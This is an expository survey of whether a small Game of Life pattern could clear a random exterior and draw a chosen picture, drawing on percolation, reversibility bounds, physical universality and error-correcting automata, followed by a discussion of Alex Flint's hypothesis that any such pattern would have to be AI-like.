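The same calculation for other success rates gives *q* = ((1 − *p*)/*p*)² whenever *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is above one half:

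| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average offspring | Chance that one line dies out | Founders needed for 99% survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 | No number is enough |
| 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 58 |
| 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 12 |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.44 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.11 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.01 | 2 |

The design can use many founders, because the two sides of the controlled region that face the exterior have room along them for about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> plots of 100,000 cells. With that many founders, survival in this model is practically certain if the success rate is even slightly above one half, and extinction is certain otherwise.

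The threshold is one half only because each copy makes two attempts. A copy that survived its failures and could make ten attempts would need a success rate of just over one tenth. Greene's figure also fits a harsher case, in which a machine makes one attempt at a time and a failure destroys it. In that case, at a success rate of 0.6, one line dies out with probability 2/3, and 20 lines all die out with probability 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup>.

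Nobody has a machine to test, so the success rate of a real attempt has not been measured. At least 100,000 stray gliders would get past armour like mscibing's while the machine cleared one plot. To succeed half the time, the machine would have to survive nearly all of them or repair the damage.

### Why survival is not coverage

The branching process assumes that every offspring has room, but on a grid neighbouring machines compete for the same plots. Suppose each copy tries to place one offspring in the plot to its right and one in the plot below. When two neighbours both succeed in the same plot, one of the successes is wasted. Mathematicians call this model oriented percolation, and numerical work puts its threshold, the success rate below which every line dies out, at about 0.645. At a success rate of 0.6, every line therefore dies out, although the branching process gave each founder's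 line a better-than-even chance of surviving.

Copies that try all four neighbouring plots do better, with a threshold of exactly one half. This happens to match Greene's figure, but a branching process with four attempts would have put the threshold at one quarter. Both models still assume that failures are independent, which would be false if an explosion wrecked several machines at once or a failed copy turned into a gun.

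Even a population that survives and spreads leaves gaps. If all four neighbours of a plot hold working machines and each independently has a 0.4 chance of failing to clear it, the plot stays uncleared 2.6 per cent of the time, which leaves about 2.6 × 10<sup>48</sup> uncleared plots on Flint's grid. Whether this matters depends on how we measure resemblance. Someone looking at the whole picture would still see a face, and a plot of settled ash does not harm its neighbours. But if the same object blocks every approach, further attempts to clear that plot are useless and may spread debris.

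### Drawing the picture and stopping

Once the machines have covered nearly all the grid, they must still turn into a smiley face. Hobson and itaibn both suggested that each copy keep track of its position and use it to decide what to draw. A parent can give its offspring its own coordinates, with one coordinate changed by one. But a copy with a wrong coordinate would pass the error on to all its descendants, which would then draw their part of the face in the wrong place. To prevent this, neighbours could compare coordinates before drawing, and a machine whose coordinates were inconsistent with most of its neighbours' could correct them.

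The machines also have to stop copying. A copy that can't distinguish a neighbour from a patch of ash will try to clear the neighbour away. It could first send a signal that only a working machine would answer. But a damaged neighbour might not answer, and its remains are harder to clear than ordinary ash because they may include guns.

Drawing should wait until the clearing is over, since stray gliders would damage a half-finished face. Each machine can keep time with a counter, which needs only 200 bits to run to 10<sup>60</sup>, and each parent can copy its current count to its offspring. If the machines need 10<sup>49</sup> steps to spread, they could all start drawing at step 10<sup>50</sup>. A lit plot of ten billion cells, with a block every five cells in each direction, needs 400 million blocks. At 10,000 steps per block, drawing them takes 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> steps, less than a thousandth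 of the time it took to clear the plot.

The old machinery can stay in place if it is inactive. A machine with a million live cells fills 0.01 per cent of its plot, far less than the 2.9 per cent that ash would fill, so it hardly shows in the picture. To make it inactive, every gun must stop, every glider in flight must hit something that absorbs it, and the last parts to run must shut themselves down without scattering debris. Hobbyists have already made a constructor in the 15-glider design remove itself in empty space. Doing so beside uncleared ash is harder, because after the shutdown nothing is left to repair the face if a stray glider hits it. The designer could keep some machines running to protect the picture, but they could also fail and damage it.

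## What theorems say about control under other rules

Any machine that draws the face must turn a huge number of different exteriors into nearly the same picture. Under some grid rules, no machine can do this, and the proof requires little more than counting.

### Reversible rules

The known laws of physics are reversible, which means that each state of the world has exactly one predecessor. In the comments on Flint's post, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that under such laws the task "must be impossible on average", and that a designer can succeed only by assuming something about the surroundings, for example that they are sparse.

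Christiano didn't say how strict the limit is, and the following calculation is not his. It uses the symbols of the formal statement, where *N* is the total number of cells, *M* is the number controlled, and *p* is the required reliability.

1. Fix a setting of the controlled region. The exterior has 2<sup>*N*−*M*</sup> equally likely fillings, so there are that many different starting states.
2. A reversible rule never sends two different states to the same state. After any number of steps, there are still 2<sup>*N*−*M*</sup> different possible outcomes.
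3. If the setting succeeds on a share *p* of the fillings, at least *p* × 2<sup>*N*−*M*</sup> different final states must count as acceptable.

If one cell of a four-cell grid is controlled and the result may have one wrong cell, the five acceptable states are the target and the four states that differ from it in one cell. The eight possible fillings of the other three cells lead to eight different outcomes, so no setting of the controlled cell can succeed on more than five of the eight fillings.

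In general, let *μ* be the share of all 2<sup>*N*</sup> states that are acceptable. Step 3 then gives *p* ≤ 2<sup>*M*</sup>*μ*. A grid filled entirely by coin tosses has probability *μ* of being acceptable, so setting *M* cells lets the designer multiply that probability by at most 2<sup>*M*</sup>.

If the target fixes *R* cells exactly and ignores the others, then *μ* = 2<sup>−*R*</sup>, and 99 per cent reliability requires *R* ≤ *M*. So the designer can bring no more cells into a chosen state than they controlled at the start, which on Flint's grid is one cell in 10<sup>20</sup>.

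Allowing errors anywhere in the picture helps very little. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on coin tosses, the share of states that differ from the target on at most a fraction *e* of the cells is no more than exp(−2*N*(½ − *e*)²), for *e* below one half. Combined with the previous bound, this gives

(½ − *e*)² ≤ (*M* ln 2 + ln(1/*p*)) / 2*N*.

With *M* = 10<sup>40</sup> and *N* = 10<sup>60</sup>, ½ − *e* is at most 5.9 × 10<sup>−11</sup>, so the best possible machine could match only about 6 more cells in every 10<sup>11</sup> than the half that coin tosses would match. Lowering the reliability *p* to 1 per cent leaves this bound almost unchanged, because ln(1/*p*) is then only 4.6, while *M* ln 2 is about 7 × 10<sup>39</sup>.

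Comparing only the density of live cells in large tiles does not help either. Suppose a tile of 1,000 by 1,000 cells counts as dark if under 49 per cent of its cells are live. Coin tosses produce such a tile less than once in 10<sup>86</sup> tries, and a picture that is half dark needs about 5 × 10<sup>53</sup> such tiles. The factor 2<sup>*M*</sup> is far too small to make up for this.

### Why Life escapes the limit

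Step 2 fails for Life because Life merges states. Nearly every random filling settles into ash, and only about 2<sup>0.19*N*</sup> states are that sparse. Life therefore maps nearly all of the 2<sup>*N*</sup> possible starting states to a tiny fraction of that many states. Even untouched ash matches a blank target 97 per cent, which is a closer match than any setting could achieve under a reversible rule.

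But merging alone doesn't give the designer any control. Under a rule that kills every cell at the first step, all starting states merge and the designer's setting makes no difference. A rule could instead have two ordinary states and some extra machine states, with machinery that overwrites ordinary cells as easily as it moves into empty ones. If the exterior contains only ordinary states, a constructor works there exactly as it would in empty space, so the answer to the control question is yes.

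Both of these rules merge states, so counting can't settle whether control is possible in Life, where debris can damage the controlling pattern. The commenter JBlack expected every pattern in Life to fail, but thought that other rules capable of computation were probably much less fragile. Another commenter suggested smooth automata such as Lenia.

### Ordered surroundings and fuel

People rearrange their surroundings even though the laws of physics appear to be reversible. In a comment on Flint's post, Charlie Steiner attributed this to their living in a special environment with low entropy. Entropy here can be taken as the number of bits needed to specify the state of the cells. A commenter called Ben added that bringing one part of a reversible world from an unknown state into a known one means scrambling something else that was known. An agent therefore needs fuel, meaning ordered material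 that it is free to disorder. It may find fuel as it goes, but it usually can't use the material it is trying to arrange as fuel.

Donald Hobson asked in the same discussion why the exterior should be random at all, since complete randomness is the highest entropy possible. A fairer question for a reversible rule would start with a sparse exterior, in which each cell is live with a small probability *q*. The number of bits per cell is then

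*H*(*q*) = −*q* log<sub>2</sub> *q* − (1 − *q*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *q*),

which is 0.081 when *q* is 1 per cent. There are about 2<sup>0.081*N*</sup> typical fillings instead of 2<sup>*N*</sup>, and the rule still has to keep them all distinct. The same counting argument now leaves the designer a good deal of freedom:

- **The machine can pile up the disorder in one place.** A completely random area can hold it all if it covers 8.1 per cent of the grid. Up to 92 per cent could then match the target exactly.
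- **It can leave the disorder spread out as scattered errors.** In that case at least about 1 per cent of the cells must be wrong, because the picture can't be cleaner than the exterior was at the start.

These are only upper limits, and a real machine might achieve much less. *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?* (Janzing, 2010) uses a different starting state, in which half of an infinite grid is random and the other half is empty. It compares the two halves to hot and cold parts of the universe, since life depends on such differences.

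Many physical laws also conserve quantities such as energy or charge, and Christiano thought that conservation was fundamental to how people build and defend structures. Conservation restricts the choice of target too. For instance, if a rule conserves the number of live cells, a half-filled grid can never become a mostly dark picture.

When Flint asked for a rule that was reversible and conserved energy, Oscar Cunningham suggested Critters, a reversible automaton. Christiano thought it also supported universal computers, and wondered why people talked about Life so much more. Cunningham replied that Critters has a more complicated rule, and that a self-copying machine there would need a supply of food. The thread contains no design for such a machine.

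Christiano also described a general way to make reversible rules, by letting the next state depend on the two previous ones. For example, a rule can apply Life's rule to the current grid, then flip the result in every cell that was live one step earlier. Two successive grids are then enough to recover the one before them, because its live cells are those where the later grid differs from what Life's rule alone would produce from the earlier grid.

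### Physical universality

Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, suggested that Flint look at physical universality, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses in *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*. Aaronson complains that many grid rules can run any computer program but may give the computer almost no power over its surroundings. Such a computer could search for counterexamples to a mathematical conjecture but couldn't build a shelter against incoming live cells.

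A rule is physically universal if it can carry out any transformation of any finite region, given a suitable setting of the surrounding cells. For example, it could swap live and dead cells throughout a thousand-by-thousand square. The same setting has to work whatever the region contains, just as the setting in the control question has to work for most exteriors.

Janzing, who introduced the idea, first considered a weaker requirement, under which the surroundings need only bring the region into any chosen final state, whatever it contained before. He rejected this as too easy because a rule that only moves the whole grid one cell to the right at each step satisfies it. The designer can place a copy of the desired pattern to the left of the region and wait for it to move in.

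Life is not physically universal. Suppose the region contains a single live cell deep inside, surrounded by dead cells. The cell dies at the next step, leaving the region identical to one that was empty from the start. Machinery outside therefore can't treat the two cases differently. But this doesn't settle the control question, because the designer wants to erase the exterior's original contents and doesn't need to recover them. Life also fails the weaker requirement, at least for exact targets, because no surroundings can produce orphans or Salo and Törmä's self-preserving patch.

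Reversibility is necessary for physical universality but not sufficient. Norman Margolus's billiard-ball automaton is reversible and can compute, but it allows walls that nothing can cross or move. If the region contains such a wall, machinery outside cannot read what is behind it or remove it.

In *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, Schaeffer (2014) constructed the first rule proved to be physically universal. It has two states and divides the grid into two-by-two blocks, whose boundaries shift one cell diagonally between steps. At each step, opposite corners of every block swap states, except in blocks with exactly three live cells, which don't change.

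A lone live cell therefore moves diagonally by one cell per step, like a particle. Two particles pass through each other. When exactly three meet in a block, the two travelling in opposite directions carry on and the third turns back.

Three-way meetings are enough for logic. Treat a particle that may or may not be present as a signal. Send one particle to meet it head-on and another to cross at right angles. The crossing particle turns back if the signal is present and continues if it is absent, so its path now carries a copy of the signal. Schaeffer uses such meetings to transform a square of 2*n* by 2*n* cells:

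1. The contents escape. After 2*n* steps the square is empty, and everything in it has left in four groups, one in each diagonal direction.
2. Particles set up outside the square intercept the groups and rearrange them into one column moving in a single direction.
3. More particles act as logic gates on the column. They reconstruct the original contents of the square, apply the transformation, and calculate which four groups would produce the result if they met in the square.
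4. Further collisions form these groups and send them back, so that they all arrive at the right moment.

The first stage works because the four groups separate the same way whichever cells were live, so the designer knows in advance where to intercept them. Schaeffer estimates that a simple transformation of a ten-by-ten square would take about 50,000 steps. According to Aaronson, Schaeffer ran the construction in Golly.

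In Schaeffer's construction, a large area controls a small region inside it, which is the reverse of Flint's question. The limit for reversible rules doesn't rule this out, because the designer sets far more cells than they want to change. Janzing and Wocjan (2018) measure the resources an operation requires by the size of the surrounding area the designer has to set.

Schaeffer's rule doesn't allow control in Flint's direction, from a small region to a large one, even if the exterior is empty. On an infinite grid, the contents of the designer's square leave in four groups, each no wider than the square, and never interact again, so they can't form a giant smiley face. Physical universality is therefore not evidence that a small region can control a large one.

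Schaeffer conjectured that a one-dimensional version exists and would need more than two states. In 2015, Salo and Törmä constructed one with 16 states in *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*. They also gave an automaton with a stricter property that Schaeffer had asked about, in which the surroundings end up in the same state whatever the region originally contained. Such an automaton can perform only reversible transformations. It can't reset a region, because neither the region nor its surroundings would retain the information about the old contents.

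Janzing also proved that, under a physically universal rule, no finite setting can guarantee that a region stays in a chosen state for ever. Suppose that some setting guaranteed this from step *t* onwards. Universality means that suitable surroundings could swap the whole arrangement with the contents of another area, more than *t* cells away. The swap can't finish before step *t*, because nothing travels faster than one cell per step, or later, because the region is by then supposed to be immune to outside influence. A finished picture could therefore never be safe against every possible exterior, although it might survive most random ones for a very long time.

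### Automata that correct errors

Aaronson described Schaeffer's construction as "wildly sensitive to the tiniest amount of noise". Other rules can withstand random errors across the whole grid throughout the run. The simplest example is Andrei Toom's rule, in which each cell takes the majority state among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours.

Suppose every cell should be dead, but some cells in a patch are live by mistake. Measure *x* eastwards and *y* northwards, and let the patch lie within the triangle where *x* and *y* are at least 0 and *x* + *y* is at most *L*. A cell on the slanting edge, where *x* + *y* = *L*, has its northern and eastern neighbours outside the triangle. Both are dead, so the cell is dead at the next step. Errors can't spread across the other two edges, because a cell just outside either edge is dead and has a dead neighbour in the vote. The slanting edge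 therefore moves inwards at every step, and the patch disappears within *L* + 1 steps. A solid 100-by-100 square of errors disappears within 199 steps. Toom proved that the majority state survives indefinitely on an infinite grid even if new errors keep appearing, as long as they are rare enough.

Toom's rule preserves only one bit of information. In 1986 Péter Gács published a one-dimensional automaton that is much more complicated but can carry out arbitrarily long computations, even though every cell has a small constant chance of error at every step. Its cells form groups called colonies. Each colony uses redundant information to simulate one cell of a similar automaton, and these simulated cells form larger colonies that do the same.

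A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose a colony can correct any single error and fails only if two occur close together. If cells fail at rate *ε*, the simulated cells fail at a rate of about *Cε*², where *C* is the number of pairs of places and times at which two errors could make the colony fail. With *C* = 10<sup>6</sup> and *ε* = 10<sup>−8</sup>, the rates at successive levels are 10<sup>−10</sup>, 10<sup>−14</sup> and 10<sup>−22</sup>. If *ε* were above 10<sup>−6</sup>, each level would be less reliable than the one below.

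Gács's result shows that machinery under a local rule can keep repairing itself indefinitely, which the sketches of spreading machines in Life lack. But Gács designed the rule for this purpose, and the colonies fill the whole line from the start. In Life, a machine would have to build its colonies among debris before they could protect it. Error correction also requires different states to merge, since a grid with a patch of errors must end up the same as one without it. A reversible rule never merges states, so it could correct errors only by moving the disorder elsewhere.

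### Steering a region from its edges

Control theorists have studied a related problem since at least 2016, when Bagnoli, El Yacoubi and Rechtman asked when a controller can steer the inside of a region by setting only the cells at its boundary (*Toward a Boundary Regional Control Problem for Boolean Cellular Automata*). In the usual one-dimensional version, the region has *n* cells, and at every step the controller sets the two cells next to its ends. A rule is regionally controllable if the controller can take every sufficiently large region from any starting state to any final state.

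*Regional Controllability of Cellular Automata as a SAT Problem* (Bagnoli, Dridi and Fatès, 2025) examines the 256 rules in which a cell's next state depends on itself and its two immediate neighbours. Some of these are peripherally linear, which means that flipping one particular outer neighbour, say the left one, always flips the result. All such rules are controllable. The controller's first choice at the left end affects the last cell of the region after exactly *n* steps, and flipping that choice flips the cell. The second choice does the same for the next-to-last cell, and so on. The controller can therefore set the cells of the final state one at a time, starting from the far end.

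Under Rule 90, for example, each cell becomes live if exactly one of its two neighbours is live. Suppose a region of three cells starts dead, the cell to its right stays dead, and the target is live, dead, live. The controller makes the left boundary cell live at the first step and dead at the next two. The region changes from 000 to 100, then 010, then the target, 101.

Bagnoli and colleagues test the other rules by giving each control problem to a SAT solver and by searching the graph of possible transitions for the shortest path between two states. In the cases they examined, only peripherally linear rules were fully controllable. For the others, the share of pairs of start and end states that the controller could connect shrank towards zero as the region grew. This pattern comes from their computed results, and they don't present a proof that it holds for all sizes.

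*New Characterization of regional controllability and controllability of deterministic cellular automata* (Dridi, 2025) proves that a one-dimensional rule is regionally controllable at every size exactly when it is chain-transitive and chain-mixing, two established ideas in the theory of dynamical systems. Both concern sequences of grid states that obey the rule except for occasional changes far from the centre. A rule is chain-transitive if such sequences can connect any two states, however far away the changes have to be. It is chain-mixing if they can also do so in every sufficiently large number of steps.

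Dridi also shows that control is impossible if the rule allows certain blocking words, which are, roughly, strings of cells that stop influence from passing. In a one-dimensional version of Flint's question, a blocking word of 20 cells would appear by chance about once in every million cells of a random exterior, so the designer's influence would usually end within a few million cells. In two dimensions, a barrier has to form a closed ring to cut off a region, so barriers that arise by chance would cut off only scattered patches.

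The controller in these studies has two advantages over Flint's designer. It knows the starting state of the region, and it can choose the boundary cells afresh at every step. If the designer lacks that knowledge, a small pattern has almost no chance of controlling a large region under the peripherally linear rules. If every cell on an infinite line starts at random, each cell's next state depends on a neighbour that acts as a fresh coin toss, so the line remains completely random at every later step. The chance that *R* chosen cells are all correct is 2<sup>−*R*</sup>, and fixing *M* cells at the start can multiply it by at most 2<sup>*M*</sup>. This is the same limit as for reversible rules, although many of these rules aren't reversible. They pass on the randomness of the exterior as well as every change at the boundary.

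In Life, flipping one neighbour of a random cell changes the cell's next state in only 98 of the 256 possible arrangements of the cell and its other seven neighbours.

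## Whether a successful pattern would have to be an agent

Flint posed the control question to make an argument about artificial intelligence. He suspected that any pattern able to draw the face would in effect be an AI, and he proposed defining AI by this kind of influence. He also warned that he had thought about these ideas for years without clarifying them to his own satisfaction. Commenter Isaac King thought the hypothesis was wrong, and several other commenters argued that a much simpler machine could draw the face.

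### Flint's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. One plausible way to draw the face is to build an AI in the controlled region. It would collect information with sensors, form hypotheses about its surroundings and act in pursuit of a goal.
2. If that works, Life permits patterns that start small and settle the state of a far larger region. The cells of the exterior, though vastly more numerous, then have little effect on the outcome.
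3. Most patterns cannot do this. A glider gun can't, and in the physical world a chair has no tendency to reshape the cosmos in its own image. Whether any pattern can do it is therefore a deep fact about a world's laws. Flint compares an AI to a nuclear reactor, which has many parts but works only because physics permits chain reactions.
4. Any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself does so through "perception, cognition, and action that are recognizably AI-like". This is the AI hypothesis.
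5. If the hypothesis is true, we can define an AI as a pattern that starts small and strongly influences the eventual shape of a much larger region.

The definition is attractive because the usual way of measuring intelligence doesn't fit Life. Researchers normally judge an agent by the actions it takes in response to its observations, which requires a boundary with inputs and outputs. Life has only cells, and it is unclear whether a glider that hits a machine counts as an observation or as damage. Applying Flint's definition requires only the starting and final states. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought this useful because people are so used to thinking of agents in terms of inputs and outputs. However, Flint admits that it may be hard to predict which patterns will have a large influence.

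The definition also requires the ability to produce any simple shape, the condition that excludes supernovae. This requirement is important because it is easy to influence a region without controlling it. Flipping one cell in an unsettled part of the grid can change the ash for some distance around, but nobody could use this to draw a chosen shape.

Step 4 is the weak point. The earlier steps show at most that an AI would be one way to control the grid, and Flint offers no argument that it is the only way. The argument may also be circular. If "AI" means a pattern with this kind of influence, the hypothesis is true by definition and we learn nothing about Life from it.

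Testing whether a successful pattern would have to be an AI requires an independent definition of AI. Ten years earlier, a commenter under *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI* had asked the poster to restate the question without the word "AI". The commenter suggested that the term could mean a self-modifying structure with an internal representation of the surrounding board and a planning algorithm that uses it. Requiring a model of the surroundings and a planner is a reasonable but demanding test of agency.

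### The link with optimisation

In an earlier essay, *The Ground of Optimization*, Flint tried to describe goal-directed behaviour without inputs and outputs. He defined an optimising system as one that evolves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting states, despite disturbances along the way. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a simple example. A satellite in orbit doesn't count as an optimising system because it doesn't return to its old path after a push.

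By that definition, an untouched Life grid is arguably an optimising system. Nearly every starting state leads to the far smaller set of ash states, even after a disturbance. But no designer chose ash as the target, and no small change would make the grid settle into something else.

The essay uses the term "retargetability" for how easily a small change to a system gives it a different target. A machine that drew the face would be very retargetable. If the program for the picture took up a few thousand cells, replacing it with the program for a quite different picture could change the final state of about half the grid, or 5 × 10<sup>59</sup> cells. The control question is thus whether an optimising system whose target depends on one small part can exist.

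### Intelligence in the machine and in its designer

itaibn considered the control question an ordinary engineering problem. It was no more AI-like than building a rocket to hit a particular target. Working out how to clear ash might take great intelligence, but the designer could supply it and put the finished method into the starting pattern.

In a later reply to Flint, itaibn distinguished outer intelligence, which is needed to create an object, from inner intelligence, which the object shows when it responds to new situations. The AI hypothesis concerns inner intelligence. itaibn thought that a machine in Life would need only a little inner intelligence, because ash varies so little that a few strategies can handle it.

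The measurements of ash support this. Correlations extend over only about 50 cells, so detailed knowledge of one patch is almost no help to a machine in predicting the next, beyond the statistics its designer already has. At the usual density, about 470 bits can record the full contents of a typical square of 50 cells a side. mscibing's scans use far less information, a single bit from each clean-up volley.

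More generally, the designer can use simulation to learn whatever is true of nearly all exteriors and build it into the machine, which then has to discover only what differs from one exterior to another, such as where the objects are. Donald Hobson added that in fast-changing surroundings an AI could usefully reason only about Life in general, and the designer could have hard-coded the conclusions of that reasoning. itaibn argued that if debris can't be cleared, no amount of reflection by the pattern will help.

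A designer might still want an AI if a suitable clearing reaction exists but is too hard for people to find, because a machine in the controlled region could search far longer than any human project. But if the search succeeded, a simpler pattern with the same reaction built in would also exist. The hypothesis covers every pattern that gains control, so the simpler one would be a counterexample even if nobody could have designed it directly.

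A machine could remove rare objects without extra thought if it carried a list of recipes and could tell the objects apart. With 1,000 bits for each of the 542,283 types in Catagolue, the list would be about 540 million bits long. If each bit were stored as the presence or absence of a block, with the blocks five cells apart, the list would cover nearly 14 billion cells. That is more than a plot of ten billion cells, so each machine would need a larger plot or a shorter list.

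A machine could instead simulate collisions with an unfamiliar object until it finds a collision that works. It would need less storage, but it would have a model and a planner. For objects the designer knows about, a stored list can replace planning. An object that occurred in even one plot in a thousand would have turned up thousands of times in the census, so a list could deal with most of what the machines met. They could leave the remaining objects alone if a few blemishes in the picture are acceptable.

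Gurkenglas reached the same conclusion about the plan of walls and bombardment, calling it "less AGI than ordinary game AI - a bundle of programmed responses". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, software that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person can.) Flint found this plausible. He suggested that Life differs from the physical universe because a machine in Life doesn't have to collect resources, and perhaps because chaos is easier to dismantle there. He then asked how to change the control question to test the hypothesis under our own physics. This was a substantial concession, since he had chosen Life to examine the hypothesis.

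### Does the physical universe need more?

Flint objected that matter is spread roughly evenly through the physical universe too, but a small device that rearranged it would seem to need something like an AI. itaibn answered that the universe is uniform only on the largest scales. At smaller scales it contains stars, planets, raindrops and many other things, and intelligence is valuable because it can deal with that variety. In Life, a random start produces small debris but no larger structures, and the region as a whole is uniform.

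This reply explains why the two cases might differ, but not how much intelligence the physical case would require. itaibn guessed that less-than-human intelligence would be enough if life is rare in the universe, but nobody has a design that would test this.

Flint said that if fairly unintelligent machines could rearrange the cosmos, he would rather study those machines than AI, because he cares about intelligence for its power to direct the future. itaibn replied that a machine matters to the future only if something produces it. If producing it takes great intelligence outside the machine, then intelligence still determines what happens, even if the machine itself has little. itaibn counted natural selection as a form of intelligence here.

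How much a design depends on a purposeful designer is partly an empirical question. In *What Can We Learn about Engineering & Innovation from Half a Century*, Stephen Wolfram compares decades of deliberate construction in Life with blind adaptive evolution. In his experiments on cellular automata, evolution could also produce what looked like sequences of new ideas. If evolution could produce a clearing machine, neither the machine nor the process that made it would need to plan. People made the parts available so far, often with the help of computer searches.

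itaibn did allow that a pattern would need some intelligence if the exterior contained intelligent rivals. Even then it would need only slightly more than they had. In chess, itaibn noted, a player rated about 300 points higher can beat another systematically. Most of the controller's intelligence would then be a response to its surroundings, and the demand for control would add little. (Under the standard rating formula, a lead of 300 points gives an expected score of 85 per cent, so to reach 99 per cent the lead would have to be about 800.) A controller might even win with less general intelligence, if a brute-force search had found some arrangement of gliders that broke through its rivals' defences. On a grid the size of Flint's, though, rivals of this kind almost certainly don't arise by chance.

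### Bacteria, trees and simpler machines

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked whether trees and bacteria, which started out small and have radically reshaped the Earth, count as having AI-like perception, cognition and action. Flint saw no fundamental difference between trees, bacteria, humans and future AIs. He contrasted them with rocks, armchairs, microwave ovens and the self-driving cars of 2021, none of which starts small and goes on to reshape a large region.

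Flint said he had almost called his claim "the life hypothesis", with "life-like" in place of "AI-like". He worried that this version might be too vague, or circular if "life-like" just meant having an outsized physical impact. Ngo replied that some of the things on Flint's list are intelligent and some aren't, and that using "AI" in such a nonstandard way would cause confusion. Flint answered that people at any mainstream robotics conference would accept the term for a robot that gathered resources and reproduced as effectively as a bacterium.

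Another commenter, AprilSR, thought that Flint's condition about supernovae already dealt with Ngo's examples, because an AI in Flint's sense must be able to produce an arbitrary state within some bounds. That seems right, since trees can't arrange the Earth's surface into any chosen picture. If Flint keeps the condition, trees and bacteria are not counterexamples, but they don't belong in the same class as AIs either. If he drops it, he is left with the claim that large-scale influence requires something like life. That claim fits the designs for Life fairly well, since most of them rely on machines that copy themselves, but it tells us much less about intelligence.

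Ngo also accused the post of "a sleight of hand". Flint treats random surroundings as the reason control is hard, but the same randomness makes it hard to build an AI that keeps working. Ngo thought that anyone who could build a stable AI could probably build a much simpler system to draw the face. Flint replied that building an AI in Life is hard because writing the software is hard.

Ngo's argument is convincing for machines that operate in the exterior. An AI there would need cleared ground, armour and a way to repair itself. A machine with all of these could draw its part of the face using its coordinates, a clock and a short program for the picture. But an AI could also stay deep inside the controlled region, where a thick border of scattered blocks would probably protect it even if no pattern could clear ash. So a stable AI might be possible in Life even if drawing the face is impossible.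 Mitchell Porter made this distinction in another comment, saying that an AI needs only stable circuits, but shaping the world also requires physical laws that allow observation and manipulation.

### Surroundings that the machine must learn about

Vanessa Kosoy objected that the control question gives the designer too much information, because Life's rule and the probability distribution of the exterior are both simple and known. In her view, an AI would be something that could reach the target while also having to learn the rule or detect patterns in the starting state.

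She suggested filling the exterior according to something like the Solomonoff prior, which favours configurations that short programs can produce. Roughly, a configuration whose shortest program has *L* bits gets a weight of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, so each extra bit halves its probability. An empty exterior would be among the likeliest because it is so simple. Others would contain repeating tiles or the output of a longer calculation, and the designer wouldn't know which to expect. A routine that suits ash could easily fail in such exteriors, so a machine that recognised the pattern around it would have an advantage.

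This version would test intelligence much better, but the difficulty of reaching 99 per cent reliability would depend on the language in which we write the programs, because the weights depend on that language. A designer could also store responses to the most likely exteriors, as with rare objects in ash. Learning becomes necessary only when there are too many exteriors that matter to list. Asking the machine to learn the rule itself is harder to make sense of, since a pattern designed for Life may fall apart under another rule before it can learn anything.

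### Six patterns and the influence test

The table below compares Flint's test, including the condition about arbitrary shapes, with the stricter definition of an agent as something with a model and a planner. Of the patterns in the table, glider guns and patterns that fill empty space exist, while the other four are hypothetical.

| Pattern | Does it pass the influence test? | Does it have a model and a planner? |
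|---|---|---|
| Glider gun | No | No |
| Pattern that fills empty space | No | No |
| Fixed routine that clears ash everywhere | No, because it can produce only a blank grid | No |
| Replicator with one built-in picture | Only if small changes to the design give other pictures | No |
| Machine that reads its picture from a tape | Yes | No |
| Protected AI that can't clear ash | No | Yes |

Flint gives the glider gun as an example of a pattern without the right kind of influence. In a random exterior, its stream of gliders clears at most a single lane. A pattern that fills empty space, the closest thing in Life to a supernova, can cover a vast area, but always with the same texture and only if the exterior starts out empty.

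The ash-clearing routine is harder to judge. If it spread across the whole grid, it would have an enormous effect and would have solved the problem no one has solved so far. It would also probe its surroundings and respond to the results, which is a sort of perception and action. Yet it fails the test because it can't draw anything. Adding coordinates and a short drawing program would make it pass, which is a surprisingly small change if the test is supposed to distinguish agents from everything else.

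The replicator with one picture shows that the test could apply to a machine or to its design. A machine that always draws a smiley face can't make an arbitrary shape, any more than a supernova can. But by changing a few thousand cells, the designer could make a second machine that draws a different picture, and the two together look like instances of one steerable design. The formal version of the control question allows a different setting for each target, so it tests the design and not the individual machine.

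The tape-reading machine passes on either reading, but it is no more intelligent than the replicator. It has the same clearing routine and copies a stored picture much as a printer does. The hypothesis may well be true if detecting a returning signal glider counts as perception and switching to retreat counts as thought, but a thermostat would also meet that standard.

By these standards, the only pattern that clearly passes isn't an agent, and the only agent fails. This doesn't yet refute Flint's claim, because it assumes that a tape-reading machine can work without a planner. If every attempt to build one turned out to need a planner, Flint would be right about Life. Nothing in the designs so far suggests this, since they need tests, counters, coordinates and perhaps a record of failed attempts.

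**The protected AI** shows the opposite problem. It might model Life in detail and solve difficult problems, but Flint's definition would exclude it because of the debris outside. The same objection applies to people, who would not survive in a random arrangement of matter. Under a reversible rule, no pattern could pass with a random exterior. Hobson gave another example, a very smart AI that doesn't want to affect the future much. It would fail because of its goals, however capable it was.

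Some of these cases would be easier to handle if a pattern counted as an AI only with respect to the surroundings in which it can steer. But an ordinary constructor would then qualify in empty space, and nothing would qualify where the debris was impossible to clear. The test is informative only when the surroundings are too varied for a fixed routine to handle but regular enough for a pattern to learn about, which is roughly what Kosoy asked for.

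### Robustness instead of reach

The AI safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar have also used Life to make ideas about optimisation precise. They call a pattern *p* robust for a property *P* within a set of contexts *C* if the grid reaches a state with property *P* when *p* starts in any context in *C*. For example, an eater is robust when the contexts contain only gliders approaching along lanes where it can absorb them, because the grid always ends up containing only the eater.

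The definition has no size requirement, so an eater counts as a modest optimising system even though it controls little beyond its own few cells. Flint's test excludes it. The control question is roughly a special case of the definition, in which the contexts are 99 per cent of all possible exteriors and the property is that the whole grid resembles the target.

Krakovna and Kumar also define retargetability and suggest that it may conflict with robustness. If a small change to a machine gives it a new target, an outside disturbance may do the same. The tape-reading machine has this weakness, since a stray glider that altered the tape could change the picture. Spare copies of the tape would reduce the risk.

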